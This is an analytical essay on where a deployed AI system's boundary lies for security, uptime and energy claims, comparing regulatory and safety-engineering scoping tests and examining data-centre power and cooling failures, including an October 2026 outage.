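# Where an AI System's Physical Boundary Ends: Deciding What Counts as Part of a Deployed System

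## What the phrase "AI system" covers

An AI system is an AI model together with the other components that let it take in inputs and produce outputs. The model consists of a very large set of numbers learned in training, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with an input to compute an output. To answer a question, a model stored on a disk needs software to load it, chips to run it, a network to carry the question and answer, electricity, cooling, and people to keep all of this working. Several companies may own different parts of this, and there is no agreement on which parts the word "system" covers.

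The meaning of "AI system" matters because people rely on claims about AI systems, such as that a model's weights cannot leave a building or that an assistant has no route to the internet. Every such claim presupposes a system boundary, a line between what somebody treats as the system and what they treat as its surroundings. Suppose a developer shows that no user can extract the weights through the chat window, but a second company keeps a copy of the weights in a file that its administrators can open. The weights are still exposed, even though the developer's test was sound.

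### Where the model stops

Developers use "model" and "system" loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product around the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a review of how lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers define both terms.

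They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. This gave 896 records, of which they kept 37 studies. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, including the main ones from the EU, the United States and China. The two searches found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". These totals count some definitions twice because both searches found them.

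The totals also overstate how many independent opinions they represent. Most of the official definitions descend from texts of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose 2019 work adapted the description of an "agent" in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The International Organization for Standardization, the US standards agency NIST and the EU all drew on the OECD, so agreement among the four bodies is closer to one opinion than to four. The OECD also revised its wording in 2024 with the EU's draft law in mind.

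The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system omits the computer. Russell and Norvig treat an agent as a program plus an architecture, meaning a computing device with sensors and actuators (the parts that act on the world). The OECD kept the sensors and actuators but replaced the program and the computer with "operational logic", an abstract mapping from inputs to outputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which under this definition consists of the radar, the engine and the mapping between them. The OECD also allows sensors and actuators to be human. Read literally, its definition can therefore include a bank employee who approves a loan based on a credit score, while excluding the processor.

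For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose a tighter definition, in which an AI model is the trained parameters and their architecture. This includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone trains and attaches to an existing model. It excludes the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any database in which the model looks things up. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these "and any additional components".

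The inner line, between model and system, works well. It fits a case in Shanghai, where a court in September 2025 convicted the two developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, over obscene output. The developers blamed the model, which another company had made, but the court looked at the system prompts and safety settings, which were their own. The outer line is much weaker because "any additional components" sets no limit, and the researchers list as unresolved whether the tools available to an AI agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal) belong to the system. They wrote for people who must divide legal duties between the maker of a model and the maker of a product, which depends on the inner line, whereas judging whether weights can leave a building requires the outer one.

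### What the official definitions leave open

The OECD currently defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words and includes "varying levels of autonomy". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the only changes to the Act's list of definitions concern safety components and smaller companies.

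The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the most detailed official account of how much hardware "machine-based" covers. The Commission takes a machine to include the hardware and software "that enable the AI system to function", and its examples of hardware are processors, memory, storage, networking units and input/output interfaces. A cooling pump is not listed, but it could count, since the items are only examples and a rack of AI chips does not function for long without cooling. It could equally be excluded, because every example is computing equipment and the Commission describes the hardware as "the infrastructure for computation". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

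People, by contrast, are placed outside the system when the Commission explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". But the explanation considers only people who supply inputs, delegate tasks and supervise. It does not mention the technician who replaces a failed drive or the contractor with a key to the server hall.

I would be wrong to put these gaps down to careless drafting.

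The Commission wrote its guidelines to help companies decide whether a product is an AI system, and so whether the Act applies to it. A company can answer that question for a chatbot without knowing whether the chatbot's electricity supply is part of the system.

Security researchers Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, use "AI system" more broadly, to mean a combination of software and hardware in which the AI is a single component. They divide the possible points of attack into learned models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Chips are therefore part of the system, but the building, its power and its cooling don't clearly fit any of the five categories.

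### One request, from the phone to the chip

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the route taken by a question that someone types to Google's Gemini assistant on a phone, in order to work out how much electricity it uses. The question travels over networks that Google does not run to the edge of Google's own network, then across a data centre's internal network to what the paper calls an AI computer. This has a host tray, with an ordinary processor and memory, and one or more trays of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic. Supporting models score, classify and route prompts alongside the main model.

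A control plane, the software that creates, places, configures and stops computing jobs, assigns the model to particular machines before the question arrives. At Google, it moves models around in near real time as demand changes. In a smaller example from *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), an operator adapts a model on a cluster of chips managed by the scheduler SLURM, keeps saved copies in Amazon's S3 storage service, and runs the model for users with the serving program vLLM, behind a gateway called Envoy that receives their requests. A server usually also has a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart or reprogram the server from outside its operating system.

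The servers depend on a physical plant for power and cooling. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), air alone cannot cool a rack that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, as racks in GPU clusters now commonly do, so operators bring liquid close to the chips. The pumps, chillers, breakers and backup generators have their own computers, known as operational technology. Operators also keep spare machines idle in case of a surge or a breakdown. The staff include engineers who change the software, often remotely; technicians who swap parts; and guards who control entry.

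Following a request is a good way to start an inventory, but it leaves the inventory incomplete. The question from the phone never reaches the saved copy of the weights in storage, the management controller, or the technician, yet each of these gives somebody access to the model.

The choice of boundary can greatly change an estimate of how much electricity a prompt uses. Elsworth and colleagues put the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the accelerators, 0.06 for the host's processor and memory, 0.02 for idle machines, and 0.02 for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. A narrower method, which counts only the accelerators and samples only the most efficient tenth of data centres, gave 0.10. Counting all four components instead of just the accelerators, with the same data centres, multiplies the figure by about 1.7. The choice of data centres accounts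 for the rest of the 2.4-fold difference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt without giving any boundary, and the Google researchers fairly object that it therefore can't be compared with other figures.

### Who owns the layers

Google designs its own accelerators and runs its own data centres, so it operates nearly everything Gemini runs on past the network edge. In other AI systems, these layers often belong to different firms.

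| Layer | Usual owner or employer |
|---|---|
| User's device | The user, or the user's employer |
| Outside networks | Telecom carriers and internet providers |
| Gateway and serving software | The model's developer, or a cloud company that sells access to the model |
| Control plane | The cloud provider |
| Servers, memory and chips | The cloud provider, or a specialist that rents out chips |
| Building, cooling and backup power | The cloud provider, or a property developer that leases to it |
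| Electricity supply | A utility, sometimes with generators on the site |
| Staff | Any of these companies, and their contractors |

Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas, is an example of this split. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The buildings come from a joint venture of the infrastructure company Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure, as RCR Wireless reported in *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*. According to Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, the plan was for Crusoe to lease the site to Oracle. So OpenAI's model runs on a second company's chips in a building that a third company helped to develop. At a neighbouring site still under construction, Microsoft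 owns the chips and will probably use them itself, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

The split arrangement also exists outside Abilene. In November 2026 the data-centre directory Baxtel reported a six-year contract under which TensorWave deploys and operates 457 megawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI, its only tenant there. Fortune (2026) printed a statement in which Anthropic attributed significant new capacity to its partnership with Amazon and Google. Its Claude models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to a company postmortem that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. "The hardware" of one assistant may therefore mean several chip designs from several suppliers.

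One party can also own a layer while another is able to act on it. Cruzes, who writes about nations that want control over their AI, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what the infrastructure is doing and change it. The same distinction applies to a single server, since Oracle may own the machine while a technician from another firm has physical access to it.

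### Terms for security claims

Parties that own and can access different things usually also trust each other to different degrees. A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts that somebody trusts to different degrees, such as the point where a developer's weights enter a cloud company's storage. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out, most production systems mix infrastructure the operator manages with infrastructure it rents. Such systems almost always contain trust boundaries.

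A threat model is a written account of what one is protecting, from whom, by what means, and on what assumptions. One might begin, "We protect the weights from outside hackers and assume that the cloud provider is honest," which excludes attacks by the provider. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security property to hold. If the control plane could copy the weights, it belongs to the trusted computing base for keeping them secret, whoever owns it.

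Security claims about containment and tamper resistance depend especially heavily on the boundary. Containment means keeping a running AI system from affecting anything outside a stated set of machines and networks. Tamper resistance means that something is hard to alter or read through physical or logical interference, while tamper evidence means only that interference leaves a visible trace.

Whether a component counts as part of an AI system depends on the claim being made about the system. Elsworth and colleagues leave the electricity used by the network inside a data centre out of their total because they estimate it to be negligible for a text prompt, which is reasonable for a claim about energy. For a claim about containment, the same network's cables are among the first things to examine, because a model that gets out will probably get out through them. Chillers belong in any complete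 energy figure, but they affect the secrecy of the weights only if something connects their controls to the servers or if the people who service them can reach the racks.

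## Choosing a test for what is inside

Auditors, regulators and safety engineers had to decide where a system ends long before anyone deployed a chatbot, and some wrote down their tests. Five of those tests could apply to an AI system. They lead to different answers, mostly because they were written for different purposes, such as holding someone responsible, keeping an audit to a manageable size, or getting manufacturers to repair security holes.

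Suppose a developer runs its model on rented servers in another company's building. Three components will serve as examples. The first is the building's chiller controller, a small computer that sets how hard the cooling machines work. The landlord owns it and keeps it on a separate network. The second is the package mirror, a server where the developer stores copies of outside software libraries so that the AI servers can install updates without reaching the internet. It holds no model weights. The third is a support engineer who works for a contractor and logs in remotely to diagnose faulty servers, using an account that can change their settings.

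### What an official signs for

In the US government, a senior official authorizes an information system to operate and explicitly accepts the risk of doing so. Circular A-130, issued by the White House budget office (OMB), defines the "authorization boundary" as "all components of an information system to be authorized for operation", except "separately authorized systems to which the information system is connected". In a footnote, OMB gives agencies "significant flexibility in determining what constitutes an information system and its associated boundary". FedRAMP, the government's programme for certifying cloud services, works from this definition and a near-identical one in NIST's Special Publication 800-37, and quotes both in its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025).

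The definition is circular as a test of what belongs to the system, because the system is whatever the official authorizes. It works much better for assigning responsibility, because it produces a list of components signed by the official responsible for them.

An agency could leave all three example components off that list. OMB uses a separate term, "environment of operation", for a system's physical surroundings, which would normally include the chiller controller, although an agency can choose to bring the building inside the boundary. The support engineer could be included or left out, because OMB counts personnel among an agency's information resources but does not require any particular person to be listed. If the corporate IT department runs the package mirror under a separate authorization, the mirror is outside the boundary by definition, but a poisoned library would still pass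 from one authorized system to the other.

### What handles or affects the data

FedRAMP used a boundary until 2025. Its *Authorization Boundary Guidance* (2021) required providers to draw a diagram with a prominent red border around everything inside the boundary. Providers had to show update services, such as those for operating systems, outside the border, but they also had to put any external service that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of federal information inside that border or another authorized one. An update service such as a package mirror can affect all three, so it is hard to see how a provider could follow both instructions for it.

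FedRAMP's *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, a draft from January 2025, criticizes the old approach on the grounds that testing ancillary services spreads assessors' effort over parts that pose negligible risk, which may make the whole less secure. *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, a second FedRAMP draft from April 2025, says the old approach also caused confusion, because an agency that uses a cloud service draws its own boundary, which always includes more than the provider's. The second draft also changed the criterion from services that "directly impact" federal information to those that "likely impact" it. The change matters for a package mirror, which affects data only indirectly, through the software that other machines install from it.

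FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to list every "information resource" in their cloud service that is likely to handle federal customers' data or "likely to impact the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that data. For certification, the cloud service consists of these resources. A first adopted version took effect on 30 May 2025 for FedRAMP's newer certification track, called 20x, and the current wording is part of a consolidated set of rules that FedRAMP launched in June 2026. New applicants on the 20x track have had to comply since 4 July 2026. The date for new applicants on the older track and all existing certification holders is 1 January 2027, but existing holders have a grace period that ends at their first independent assessment begun after that date.

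FedRAMP (2026) follows federal law in defining "information resources" as "information and related resources, such as personnel, equipment, funds, and information technology", and adds that employees, policies and procedures count. "Handle" covers any action taken with information. "Federal customer data" excludes account information and telemetry that the provider generates, but the provider must still include such metadata where it meets the main criterion.

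To apply this test, an AI developer has to consider the weights and the running model instead of federal customer data. All three components then fall inside the boundary. The chiller controller doesn't handle the weights, but it can affect availability because servers shut down when they overheat. The package mirror can affect integrity, and the engineer can affect all three properties. Two of the components belong to other companies, and FedRAMP has somewhat relaxed its requirements for outside services. The April 2025 draft would have put "all aspects" of an uncertified outside service in scope wherever the criterion applied. The current rule requires a provider to document how it uses such a resource, why, and what it does to reduce the potential impact.

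The weak point is the word "likely", which FedRAMP defines as a reasonable degree of probability based on context. This is workable for chillers, because operators have records of how often they fail, but much less workable for deliberate attacks, because attackers can choose their route. If everyone agrees that the package mirror is an unlikely target and stops checking it, attackers have more reason to choose it.

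### What connects to it

Shops, banks and payment companies have applied a stricter test for years. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) covers the people, processes and components that "store, process, or transmit" card data. It also covers components with "unrestricted connectivity" to those, and "system components, people, and processes that could impact the security of cardholder data". Its examples include servers, printers, badge readers, security cameras, code repositories and software deployment tools.

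Getting a component out of scope is deliberately hard. The company must isolate it so well that it could not affect the security of card data "even if that component was compromised". The criterion is whether the component "could" affect that security, where FedRAMP uses "likely", and it assumes that an attacker has already taken over the component.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) adds the starting assumption that everything is in scope until somebody verifies otherwise. It does so because, in real breaches, attackers commonly break into a system that the company had deemed out of scope and move from there, machine by machine, towards the card data. On a "flat" network, one without internal barriers, a single machine that stores card data brings every other machine into scope. The Council has since published a *New Information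 Supplement* on scoping for modern network architectures, but the 2017 document remains useful for its worked examples.

If weights take the place of card data, the package mirror is inside, because the Council lists patch distribution among the services that bring a system into scope. The support engineer is also inside, and a company has to identify every remote-support connection from a third party. The chiller controller is inside if it shares a flat network with the servers, whatever its function, but outside if it is on a properly isolated network, because overheating a server does not expose card numbers or weights.

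### What the product cannot work without

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep digital products secure throughout their life, so manufacturers need to know how much of the cloud behind a product counts as part of it. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that the Act covers software and hardware products together with their "remote data processing" solutions. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) gives two conditions for this "data processing at a distance". The manufacturer must have designed and developed the software, or someone must have done so under the manufacturer's responsibility. The processing must also be something "the absence of which would prevent the product" from performing one of its functions.

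Manufacturers found this hard to apply. In July 2025 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that it was still unclear which cloud services fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission published final guidance on 27 July 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons, the earlier draft defined remote data processing as the software elements, not the hardware underneath. Manufacturers have had to report under the Act since 11 September 2026, as the Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Most other obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

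The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar condition. A digital service counts as a "related service" if it is integrated into or interconnected with a product in such a way that the product could not perform one of its functions without the service. The directive governs compensation for people harmed by defective products, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

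In a chat app whose developer runs the model in the cloud, the serving software should meet both conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, since the developer wrote it and the app can't answer without it. The chiller controller meets only one condition, because the app would soon fail without cooling but the developer did not design the controller's software. That software probably belongs to a separate product with its own manufacturer. The engineer is a person and so isn't data processing.

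The test also excludes the package mirror, because the app keeps running if the mirror is unavailable for an afternoon and only updates are delayed. But if an attacker replaces a library on the mirror, the servers may install it and the attacker may be able to read the weights. The condition considers only what happens when a component is absent, so it cannot identify one that is dangerous because of what it does while present. This is not a serious defect in a law that has to say who is responsible for which software, but it makes the condition a poor guide for security claims about what an attacker can reach.

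### What keeps the hazard in check

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control, in which nothing kept the system within safe limits. Her method starts with a loss that people want to prevent. The analyst works back to the hazards, which are system states that lead to the loss when outside conditions are bad enough, and then maps whatever constrains those hazards. The map includes hardware, software, operators, their managers, and the regulators above them.

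Leveson also points out that an accident can happen without any part failing. Suppose the chiller controller slows the pumps to save electricity, as its programmers intended, while the control plane moves a heavy job onto the row of racks those pumps cool. The servers overheat even though both systems worked correctly. Someone listing the parts that might fail would miss this accident, but might find it by mapping who or what controls the temperature and what information each controller uses.

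Which components are inside then depends on the hazard. If the hazard is overheating, the chiller controller is near the centre of the map and the package mirror is at most on the edge. If the hazard is an outsider obtaining the weights, the chiller controller is outside, and the mirror is inside because its checks on incoming libraries are one of the constraints. The support engineer is inside under either hazard, as are people the other tests easily miss, such as the manager who approved the engineer's account and can close it.

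### Where the five disagree

| Test | Chiller controller | Package mirror | Support engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Usually outside, as part of the surroundings | Up to the agency; outside if separately authorized | Up to the agency |
| Handling or impact | Inside, through availability | Inside, through integrity | Inside |
| Connection | Outside if properly isolated | Inside | Inside |
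| Product | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Control | Inside if the hazard is overheating | Inside if the hazard is theft of the weights | Inside |

The tests in this table give different answers without getting any facts wrong. They differ on the chiller controller because FedRAMP counts an interruption of service as a harm, while the card industry is mainly concerned with theft. They differ on the mirror because some tests depend on what an attacker could do with a component, while the product test depends only on whether the product would work without it. The product test leaves out the engineer because it covers goods and the software behind them, not people with passwords.

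Confidentiality, integrity and availability are different promises, and a single list of components that covers all three will be too long for any one of them. A reader who wants to know whether the weights are secret would get a list that includes the chillers and doesn't show which entries matter for secrecy. The best single test for every AI system would probably be FedRAMP's, which is broad, current and short, but it would still have this problem.

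### A test tied to the claim

The alternative is to start from a claim P about the system. A component counts as inside the system for that claim if one of the failures or attackers considered could change the component in a way that makes P false.

Most of this test is already in older ones. The card industry's condition for leaving a component out is the same idea with P fixed as "card data stays secure". Leveson's hazard is roughly the negation of a claim. When P is a security property, the components that pass the test are the trusted computing base. This version also works for claims about uptime or energy, and for people as well as machines.

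"Change" must cover breakdown, disappearance, deliberate alteration, misuse by someone with legitimate access, and, following Leveson, an ordinary action at the wrong moment. "The failures and attackers considered" are those in the threat model. A claim without a threat model has no definite boundary under this test, which seems right, since nobody could check such a claim.

When a component has a backup, the test should consider combinations of changes. Suppose a hall has two chiller controllers and either one can keep it cool. Changing only one can't make "the servers stay cool" false, so testing each controller separately would put both outside, even though the servers need at least one of them. Component c should instead count as inside for P if the threat model allows some change or combination of changes that makes P false, but that would leave P true if c stayed as it was. Both controllers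 are then inside whenever the threat model allows both to fail at once. It generally should if they run the same software, because one bug could stop both.

Two claims about the example system show how the boundary moves:

- **"Nobody outside the company can copy the weights."** The threat model includes outside hackers and assumes that all staff, including contractors' staff, are honest. The package mirror is inside, because a hacker who alters a library could get code running next to the weights. So is the support engineer, despite the assumption of honesty, because a hacker can steal an honest person's password. The chiller controller is outside if its network really has no path to the servers.
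- **"The service keeps running through a heatwave."** The threat model includes equipment failures and human error, and no attackers. The chiller controller is inside. The engineer is inside, since a mistaken command can stop a server. The mirror is inside as well, because a faulty update could crash the servers, unless the developer freezes updates until the weather cools.

One drawback of the test is that it gives a different boundary for every claim, so a company that makes ten claims may need ten lists. Much of the work overlaps, but an auditor would still prefer a single list, and a legislator who has to assign duties in advance more or less needs one.

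The test is also open to abuse, because a developer who wants a small boundary can make a narrow claim. For example, the earlier claim about extracting weights through the chat window leaves out the mirror, the engineer and the cloud provider. The test can show what a claim depends on but not whether the claim was worth making, so the people who rely on P should write it, or at least agree to its wording.

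The word "could" causes a different problem, because people applying the test can only consider the paths they know of. If nobody knows that a technician once ran a cable from the building network to the server network, nobody will list the chiller controller for a claim about secrecy. It helps to start with the card industry's assumption that every component counts as inside until somebody shows that it can't make P false. Ignorance then makes the list longer, which costs money, but doesn't leave out components that matter.

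### Does the power grid belong to the system?

An obvious objection to this test is that it has no natural end. A blackout could make "the service keeps running" false, so the grid counts as part of the system. The power stations on the grid burn gas, so the pipelines count too, and so do the people who maintain them. A definition of "AI system" that includes the gas industry seems too broad.

For a claim about secrecy, the power grid is usually outside the system, because a blackout does not copy the weights to anyone. But some electrically held doors unlock when the power fails, so that people can get out in a fire. If the server hall has such doors and the threat model includes burglars, the grid is inside the system for that claim, because a blackout could let a burglar in.

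For uptime, the objection is correct and the grid is inside. Drawing the line at the property fence would take the grid off the list, but the service would still depend on it. Leveson advises engineers to draw the system around the things its designers have some control over, which is sensible for people deciding what to redesign. But somebody judging the finished claim also has to count things outside the developer's control, such as the landlord's chiller controller in the example, which can take the service down.

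The objection does show that whether a claim depends on something and whether somebody must examine it are separate questions. Scoping rules already separate them. Under the card industry's 2017 guidance, a component can be in scope without every requirement applying to it. The guidance also puts the public internet out of scope because no shop could audit it, but shops must still protect their own systems against it. The power grid can be treated the same way. Nobody at the developer has to inspect a power station, but somebody has to decide what happens in the data hall when the power goes off.

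### Where to stop, and what it costs

There are three defensible ways to stop following a chain of dependence. Each gives readers of the claim something to check, unlike the statement "we considered that out of scope."

The strongest reason to stop tracing dependencies is an **independent safeguard**, which keeps the claim true whatever happens further along the chain. With batteries, generators and fuel for 48 hours, the developer can stop at the generators, without considering pipelines, if it limits the claim to "the service survives a grid failure of up to 48 hours". For the package mirror, the servers could refuse any library that lacks a valid signature from the developer's review team. If the reviewers do their job, an attacker who takes over the mirror can then hold back updates but can't introduce new code.

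A safeguard adds equipment, upkeep and more items to the list of what is inside. The list must include the safeguard and the parts it relies on, such as the switch that starts the generators, or the signing key and the module that protects it (which may have its own boundary under the US standard FIPS 140-3). The developer also has to show repeatedly that the safeguard is independent. Companies that use network barriers to keep systems out of card-data scope must commission a simulated attack on those barriers at least once a year, or every six months for service providers, according to the Council's guidance. Generators also need regular test runs before they can be trusted.

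A **monitored interface** suits components that must have access, such as the support engineer. Everything that passes between the component and the system has to go through one narrow point, where it is monitored. In one of the PCI Security Standards Council's worked examples, an administrator's workstation is on the ordinary office network and can reach the protected systems only through a "jump box", a hardened computer in between. Logging in requires a second factor besides the password, such as a smart card, and the administrator has separate accounts for the jump box and the protected systems. Monitoring tools stop card data from moving onto the jump box, and staff can manage the box only from a console physically attached to it.

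Under this arrangement, the administrator and the workstation remain fully in scope, but the rest of the office network can stay out. Similarly, the support engineer's account and laptop would stay in scope, while the contractor's other staff and machines could be left out. Repairs take longer because every session goes through the bottleneck, and the company has to pay people to read the alerts. Where the monitoring detects an action without blocking it, the company also has to weaken its claim from "nobody can copy the weights" to "we would notice an attempt within an hour", and a thief may be able to copy them in that time.

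The easiest way to stop extending the boundary is to record an **assumption with a named owner**. The developer writes, for example, "We assume that the landlord keeps the building network separate from the server network," and puts a person's name beside it. This brings back the most useful part of the authorization test, a person who has explicitly accepted a risk. FedRAMP's rule on third-party resources takes a similar approach, requiring the provider to document the use, the justification and any compensating measures.

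Writing down an assumption takes almost no effort, but it adds no protection. If the landlord joins the two networks, the weights are exposed anyway. The written assumption does let the developer make an honest conditional claim. A customer can read "the weights are secret provided that the landlord keeps the networks apart" and decide whether to trust the landlord. The owner must be able to find out whether the assumption still holds, which here requires a right in the lease to inspect the network and someone competent to do it. The assumption should also have an expiry date. Under the card standard, companies confirm their scope every year, and a year seems a generous limit for an assumption about a building where contractors are still moving cables.

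## Counting power, cooling and the building

An AI service stays up only while breakers, pumps, generators and the small computers that control them keep working, so all this equipment is part of the system for a claim such as "the service is available 99.99% of the time". It is harder to count than servers because many servers share one pump or cable, and a machine listed as another's backup may stop at the same moment for the same reason.

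### How electricity gets in and heat gets out

Electricity comes from the utility company through one or more feeds. It passes through switchgear, the large circuit breakers that connect or isolate each feed, and then through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), typically a bank of batteries that carries the load until diesel generators start. Power distribution units divide the supply among the racks.

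Supermicro's datasheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists the operating power of a rack with 72 Nvidia GPUs as 125 to 135 kilowatts. Nvidia puts the older norm at 20 kilowatts. Almost all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat, which has to leave the rack as fast as the chips produce it.

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the main chips. The warmed coolant then goes to a coolant distribution unit, which passes the heat to the building's separate water loop. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, this unit also regulates the flow, temperature and pressure of the coolant that reaches each cabinet. The building's water carries the heat to chillers, cooling towers or outdoor radiators. Fans still cool the smaller parts of most liquid-cooled servers, so the hall also needs air cooling.

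Ownership of a liquid cooling system can change partway along the pipe. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) describes the arrangement at Equinix, which rents out data-centre space. The customer, the equipment maker and the building's operator have to agree on temperature, pressure and flow. A list of components that stops at the rack door therefore includes only part of the cooling system.

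Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers, read the sensors and switch the breakers, pumps and generators. A building management system supervises the PLCs, and often the lighting, door locks and fire alarms.

### How long chips last without coolant

The best-documented measurement of how soon servers slow down after losing cooling predates today's hardware. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals from ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, reports that liquid-cooled servers at full load began to throttle about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped. Throttling means that a chip slows itself down to limit its temperature. For air-cooled servers, ASHRAE gives a thermal time constant of 5 to 10 minutes, which is not quite the same quantity but indicates that they heat up much more slowly.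 The liquid-cooled servers tested were rated at no more than 160 watts each. ASHRAE wants new tests with up to 1,000 watts per chip, but bids closed only in December 2025.

Denser equipment heats up faster when cooling stops. If no heat leaves a unit, its temperature rises at a rate equal to its power divided by its heat capacity. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates this rate for a 5-kilowatt, 25-kilogram unit in which each kilogram absorbs 500 joules per degree. The unit warms by 5,000 ÷ (25 × 500) = 0.4 degrees a second, so it uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. Doubling the power without adding mass would halve that time. The paper concerns data centres in space, but the same arithmetic applies on the ground.

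That minute is an average over the whole unit. The chip is the lightest part and heats first, which may explain why Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* states that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells the protection it recommends there. Still, until somebody publishes measurements on current dense racks, a range from seconds to about a minute is a sensible assumption.

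A generator that starts promptly may not restore cooling soon enough. *The Heat Is On But the CRACs Are Off Now What*, in ACHR News, describes a model of a cooling plant restarting after a power cut. The first generator supplies power after 10 seconds and the secondary pumps restart after 20, but full cooling returns only after eight and a half minutes. Air-cooled servers can often keep running through part of that delay, but for liquid-cooled servers the first half-minute is critical. ASHRAE notes that chillers and pumps typically have no battery backup. The servers do, so during a power cut they can keep producing heat at full power while the coolant stands still.

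Engineers can give the chips more time by adding thermal inertia, for instance a tank of cool water. ASHRAE recommended this in 2024, along with plans for moving work elsewhere before the servers throttle, according to DatacenterDynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. But according to the paper on orbital data centres, moving work can preserve the service but is too slow to protect the chips, which need an automatic cut-off that acts within a few seconds at most. This seems right for dense racks. After a cut-off the machines have to restart, so losing cooling for a minute can interrupt the service for much longer.

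Liquid cooling spread among users who could tolerate such interruptions. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency considerations with DLC* (2023) describes its growth in scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and neural network training, where work often runs in batches and a thermal shutdown doesn't directly cost revenue. Interruptions matter more for a chat assistant with paying customers, so the list of components for a claim about its uptime should include the pumps' own power supply and the automatic cut-off.

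### Accidents in which the backups failed too

The Google data centre in London that failed in October 2026 had two utility feeds, a complete duplicate power path for every critical load, batteries, generators, and a standby utility connection that staff could switch to by hand. It also had an active and a standby programmable logic controller (PLC) to start the generators. Google Cloud (2026) published an unusually full report on how these systems failed to keep the servers running.

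On 14 October, a quarterly generator test revealed faults. Engineers opened the breaker on feed B to make repairs, which left feed A supplying the whole site. At 06:53 on 20 October, an underground utility cable outside the site failed, and feed A lost power. The batteries could last about five minutes, which should have been enough time to start the generators.

The generators never got a start signal. The PLCs checked for voltage on the utility's side of the breakers. Feed B still had voltage there, but its open breaker kept the electricity from reaching the servers. Both PLCs ran the same logic and shared the same sensors, so both detected a normal supply. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely, but the PLCs blocked the command because of the same reading. By 07:00 the batteries were empty. Power from the standby connection began to return at 07:54.

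Google says the main disruption lasted 6 hours 8 minutes. Power returned to the data halls after about 80 minutes, and much of the remaining time was spent recovering storage devices that had lost power without shutting down properly. Customers lost virtual machines, disks, databases and computing clusters, and software dependencies spread some of the problems to buildings that still had power. An earlier version of the report also lists Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' AI models, among the affected products. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank among the affected businesses.

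This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several components counted as independent backups. The two PLCs protected the site against a burnt-out circuit board, but not against a mistake in the logic they shared. The voltage readings were also correct, so this is close to the kind of accident Leveson describes, caused by how working parts are combined. An inventory listing "two generator controllers" would not have revealed the problem. Listing the control logic and the sensors separately might have prompted somebody to ask what happens when a breaker is open.

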